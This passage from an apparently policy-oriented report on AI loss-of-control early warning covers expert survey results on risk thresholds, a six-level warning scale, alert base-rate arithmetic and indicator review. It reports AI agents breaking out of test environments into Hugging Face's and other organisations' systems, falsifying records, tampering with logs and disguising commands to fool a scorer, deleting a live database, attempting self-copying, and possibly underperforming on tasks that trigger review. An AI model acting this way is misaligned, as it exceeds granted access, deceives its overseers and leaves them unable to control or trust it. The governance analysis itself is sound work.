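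The experts firmly rejected leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected leaving them to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include researchers, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and then that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54).

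Training compute divided the experts more than any other subject. It is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is even less reliable as a guide to the harm the model might cause. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. A model that needs 4 × 10²⁵ operations today would need only 5 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below the threshold.

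Experts from companies tended to disagree that compute should be used to identify systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while other experts tended to agree (0.79). The published averages are consistent with as few as 12 company experts and 33 others, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Experts agreed much more widely that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20). The agency could reasonably use compute to decide which new models to test first, and base its alerts on models' abilities and on events.

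The survey also supports using thresholds to trigger reviews. The experts agreed strongly that a company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), but on average they were neutral about strict rules such as a ban on release (0.00). Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied so.

### Warning levels from 0 to 5

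Officials who read the dashboard may want a single answer to how serious the situation is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer a scale for loss of control, modelled partly on the UK's terrorism threat levels. It is based on their seven indicators, and in shortened form it reads:

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 Baseline (white) | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 Low (green) | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
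| 2 Medium (yellow) | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 High (orange) | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; behaviour that has become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4 Severe (red) | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
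| 5 Emergency (black) | Controls fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective, and harm at scale |

In February 2026, the three authors took no position on the current level. After the summer's break-ins, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* put the incidents at Level 2, although it identified five of the seven indicators among them. The published conditions could support any level from 1 to 4 for the attack on Hugging Face:

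| Fact about the attack | Level it suggests |
|---|---|
| The agents were taking a test that was supposed to be isolated | 1 |
| They broke into a real company's systems | 2 |
| Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during tests | 3 |
| Some agents falsified records, and the victim had to repair the damage | 4 |

Much of the uncertainty comes from the "and/or" that joins the conditions within most levels. If one condition is enough, Level 4 had already been reached before the scale was published. The report itself assigns three indicators to a single case, the coding assistant that deleted a live database. If every condition is necessary, a single extremely serious event could never reach Level 4, because it would not be widespread.

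"Widespread" has no numerical threshold either. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted internally to at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits, according to the Czech news report *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (volny.centrum.cz). OpenAI rejects the allegations as presented. It is unclear whether 80 cases at one developer would count as widespread or as one company's problem, and whether an attack by about 700 agents would count as one incident or hundreds.

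Concealment is just as open to interpretation. AND Magazine's *Part 2* relays an investigation by METR and Redwood Research in which agents tampered with logs and disguised the commands they were running. The disguised commands appeared in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators reviewed. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not a person, so analysts could reasonably disagree about whether this counts as strategic concealment on the scale.

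Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked credentials, hired forensic specialists and informed the police. Having to respond this way is a measurable harm, but a small one compared with the disasters the scale is meant to help prevent.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma suggests a clearer test for the step from Level 3 to Level 4, which depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Hugging Face contained the attack, which would keep it below Level 4. Level 3 then seems a better fit than Level 2, since two developers' agents did similar things within a few months and the institute found several indicators together. The institute could defend Level 2 by arguing that the agents were being tested and were not in ordinary commercial use.

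The level also depends on which risk the scale is for. OT-ISAC, which shares security warnings with its member organisations, classed the same attack as information only, not an urgent warning, because nobody had confirmed damage to critical infrastructure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades events by severity and persistence. On its scale, the attack would probably be a "deviation", the lowest of three degrees, which covers harm too limited to count as a national-level event.

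The agency can keep the six levels if it rewrites the conditions. It could require at least two conditions for each level and define "widespread" as, say, ten cases at three or more developers within 90 days. It should also publish a "yes", "no" or "disputed" for every condition, so readers who disagree with one answer can work out the level themselves.

### How many alerts are true

Raising an alert asks other people to act, so the agency needs to know how often its alerts will be right. Suppose the chance that a serious danger is developing in any given month is 1%. The indicator detects 90% of real dangers and also gives a false alarm in 5% of the months without one. In 10,000 months:

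- 100 months contain a real danger, and the indicator raises an alert in 90 of them
- 9,900 months contain none, and the indicator raises an alert in 495 of them

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15%, are true. The indicator is fairly accurate, but real dangers are so rare that false alerts outnumber true ones.

| Change | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The indicator detects every danger | 17% |
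| False alarms fall from 5% to 1% | 48% |
| The monthly chance of danger is 0.1% | 2% |

Reducing false alarms therefore improves the alerts far more than improving detection does, but better detection still matters because it catches dangers that would otherwise be missed.

A 15.4% chance of danger justifies some responses but not others. Suppose a restriction on a risky AI service costs $4 million and prevents $10 million of damage if the danger is real. Imposing it after every alert would prevent an average of about $1.5 million of damage per alert (15.4% of $10 million), for an average net loss of about $2.5 million.

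Reviewing alerts before acting on them makes needless restrictions less likely. Suppose a review costs $20,000, confirms 90% of real dangers and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms. Of the 585 alerts, it would confirm 81 true ones and about 50 false ones, so 62% of confirmed alerts would be true. Restricting the service only after confirmation would gain about $470,000 per alert on average, after paying for the review.

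However, the indicator misses ten of the 100 real dangers and the review dismisses nine more, so 19 go without a response. The calculation assumes that the review uses evidence beyond the source that triggered the alert.

When potential losses are large enough, the agency should argue for a permanent measure instead of waiting for an indicator to cross a threshold. For example, if the danger could cause $10 billion of damage, the $4 million restriction would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.04%. The monthly chance of danger is already 1%, even without an alert.

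### Warnings that never come or that people ignore

An alert system is useful only if some warning arrives in time and people respond to it. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that neither is certain. It says an AI system capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any visible disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. AI companies could then blame the people who misused it, or claim that a smarter model would have refused to help. Even a huge shock may change little. According to the supplement, research to make viruses more dangerous continued largely unchecked after COVID-19, although experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as the cause.

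People may also get used to warnings. *The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that a language model was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, so others rightly dismiss it, and that they are then in the habit of dismissing it when the technology improves and the concern becomes serious. Grace (2021) examines Yudkowsky's related argument that fire alarms work mainly by making it socially acceptable to react to a possible fire, and that no event in AI will do the same.

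People sometimes ignore good warnings too. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how OceanGate, a submersible company, fired an employee who refused to authorise crewed tests until the hull had been scanned for flaws. He had also argued that monitoring the hull was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds.

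The events of 2026 support part of the objection. People responded to the attack on Hugging Face but disagreed about what it meant. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Soares, who took the attack as a warning not to make models smarter, and the head of an AI governance company, who expected it to lead to more rigorous testing and containment. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) observes that AI companies did tighten containment quickly, but she argues that the ability to detect loss of control still lags behind what the systems can do.

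The best reply is to agree on responses beforehand, which the supplement also recommends in general terms. An official who signs the "action" field before any alert is raised will find it harder to explain one away later, when a review is inconvenient. If the official misses the deadline for the action, the dashboard should show that too.

Agreement in advance can also limit the Lemoine effect if the agency records why it dismissed each alert. Suppose it dismisses an alert in May because an agent that tried to copy itself to another server failed at the first step. If an agent completes that step in October, the May reason no longer applies, and the agency has to review the new case. Without the record, somebody would probably dismiss the October alert on the grounds that agents have been trying this for months.

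The dashboard can't help against a danger that gives no sign. Protections against the gravest risks therefore need a minimum level that applies whatever the indicators show. Hospitals, for example, should be able to disconnect an AI agent before anyone raises an alert about agents.

### Reviewing, replacing and retiring indicators

Even a good indicator can lose its value. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law (1.20), which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A company that knows which hacking tasks lead to a review has a reason to make its model do badly on them. The agency should rescore every indicator once a year, and sooner in these cases:

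| What has happened | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| The leading models score near 100% | Introduce a harder test and run at least two models on both |
| A yes-or-no indicator has already fired | Track the number or seriousness of cases instead |
| The source has changed its method | Mark a break in the series and ask for older values under the new method |
| The indicator has given three false alarms in twelve months | Check the source and the threshold |
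| A danger developed without an alert | Find out whether the data, the definition or the threshold was at fault |
| Nobody can carry out the attached action any more | Find a new owner or retire the indicator |

Three false alarms a year is a sensible limit because an indicator with a 5% chance of a false alarm each month would reach it in only about 2% of years.

A lack of alerts is a much weaker reason to retire an indicator. With the numbers from the false-alarm example, a good indicator has a 24% chance of raising no alert in two years. If the agency removed every indicator that had raised no alerts, it would lose many of those meant to detect rare disasters.

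The person responsible for an indicator should not be able to change its threshold alone, and nobody should change it while a reading is close to it. Otherwise the agency could avoid an awkward review by changing or removing the threshold, as xAI removed capability thresholds from its final safety policy. When a threshold changes, the indicator's entry should keep the old threshold, the date of the change and the reason.

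When the agency replaces an indicator, it should keep the old series and chart the new one as a separate line, with a marked break between them. Suppose two models score 94% and 97% on the old hacking test, and 38% and 55% on its replacement. The gain is three points on the old test and 17 on the new one, and two models are too few for a reliable conversion between the scales. The agency should still run the old test once a year, which takes little effort and lets later analysts compare new models with those from before the change. The yearly results can also show whether a sudden rise came from the models or from the new test.

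Rejected candidates need a record too, though a short one is enough:

| Candidate | Reason for rejection | What would reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that AI leads | Data quality below the minimum | A company lets outsiders rate a random sample of the work |
| Total number of AI incident reports | Mixes changes in use, harm and publicity | A reporting system with a fixed definition and figures on use |
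| How closely models can imitate a voice | Hacking tests scored at least as high on every criterion | Losses from voice fraud rise sharply |

The list of rejected indicators helps the agency avoid repeating old arguments and gives people whose proposals failed something specific to work on. After a missed danger, the team can also use it to check whether a rejected indicator would have given a warning.

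That check calls for caution because the agency rejected 35 candidates. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in the month before the event, the chance that at least one would have seemed to predict it is 1 − 0.95³⁵, or about 83%. A single apparent success is therefore no reason to bring a candidate back, but a candidate that would have raised an alert before several separate events is worth rescoring.
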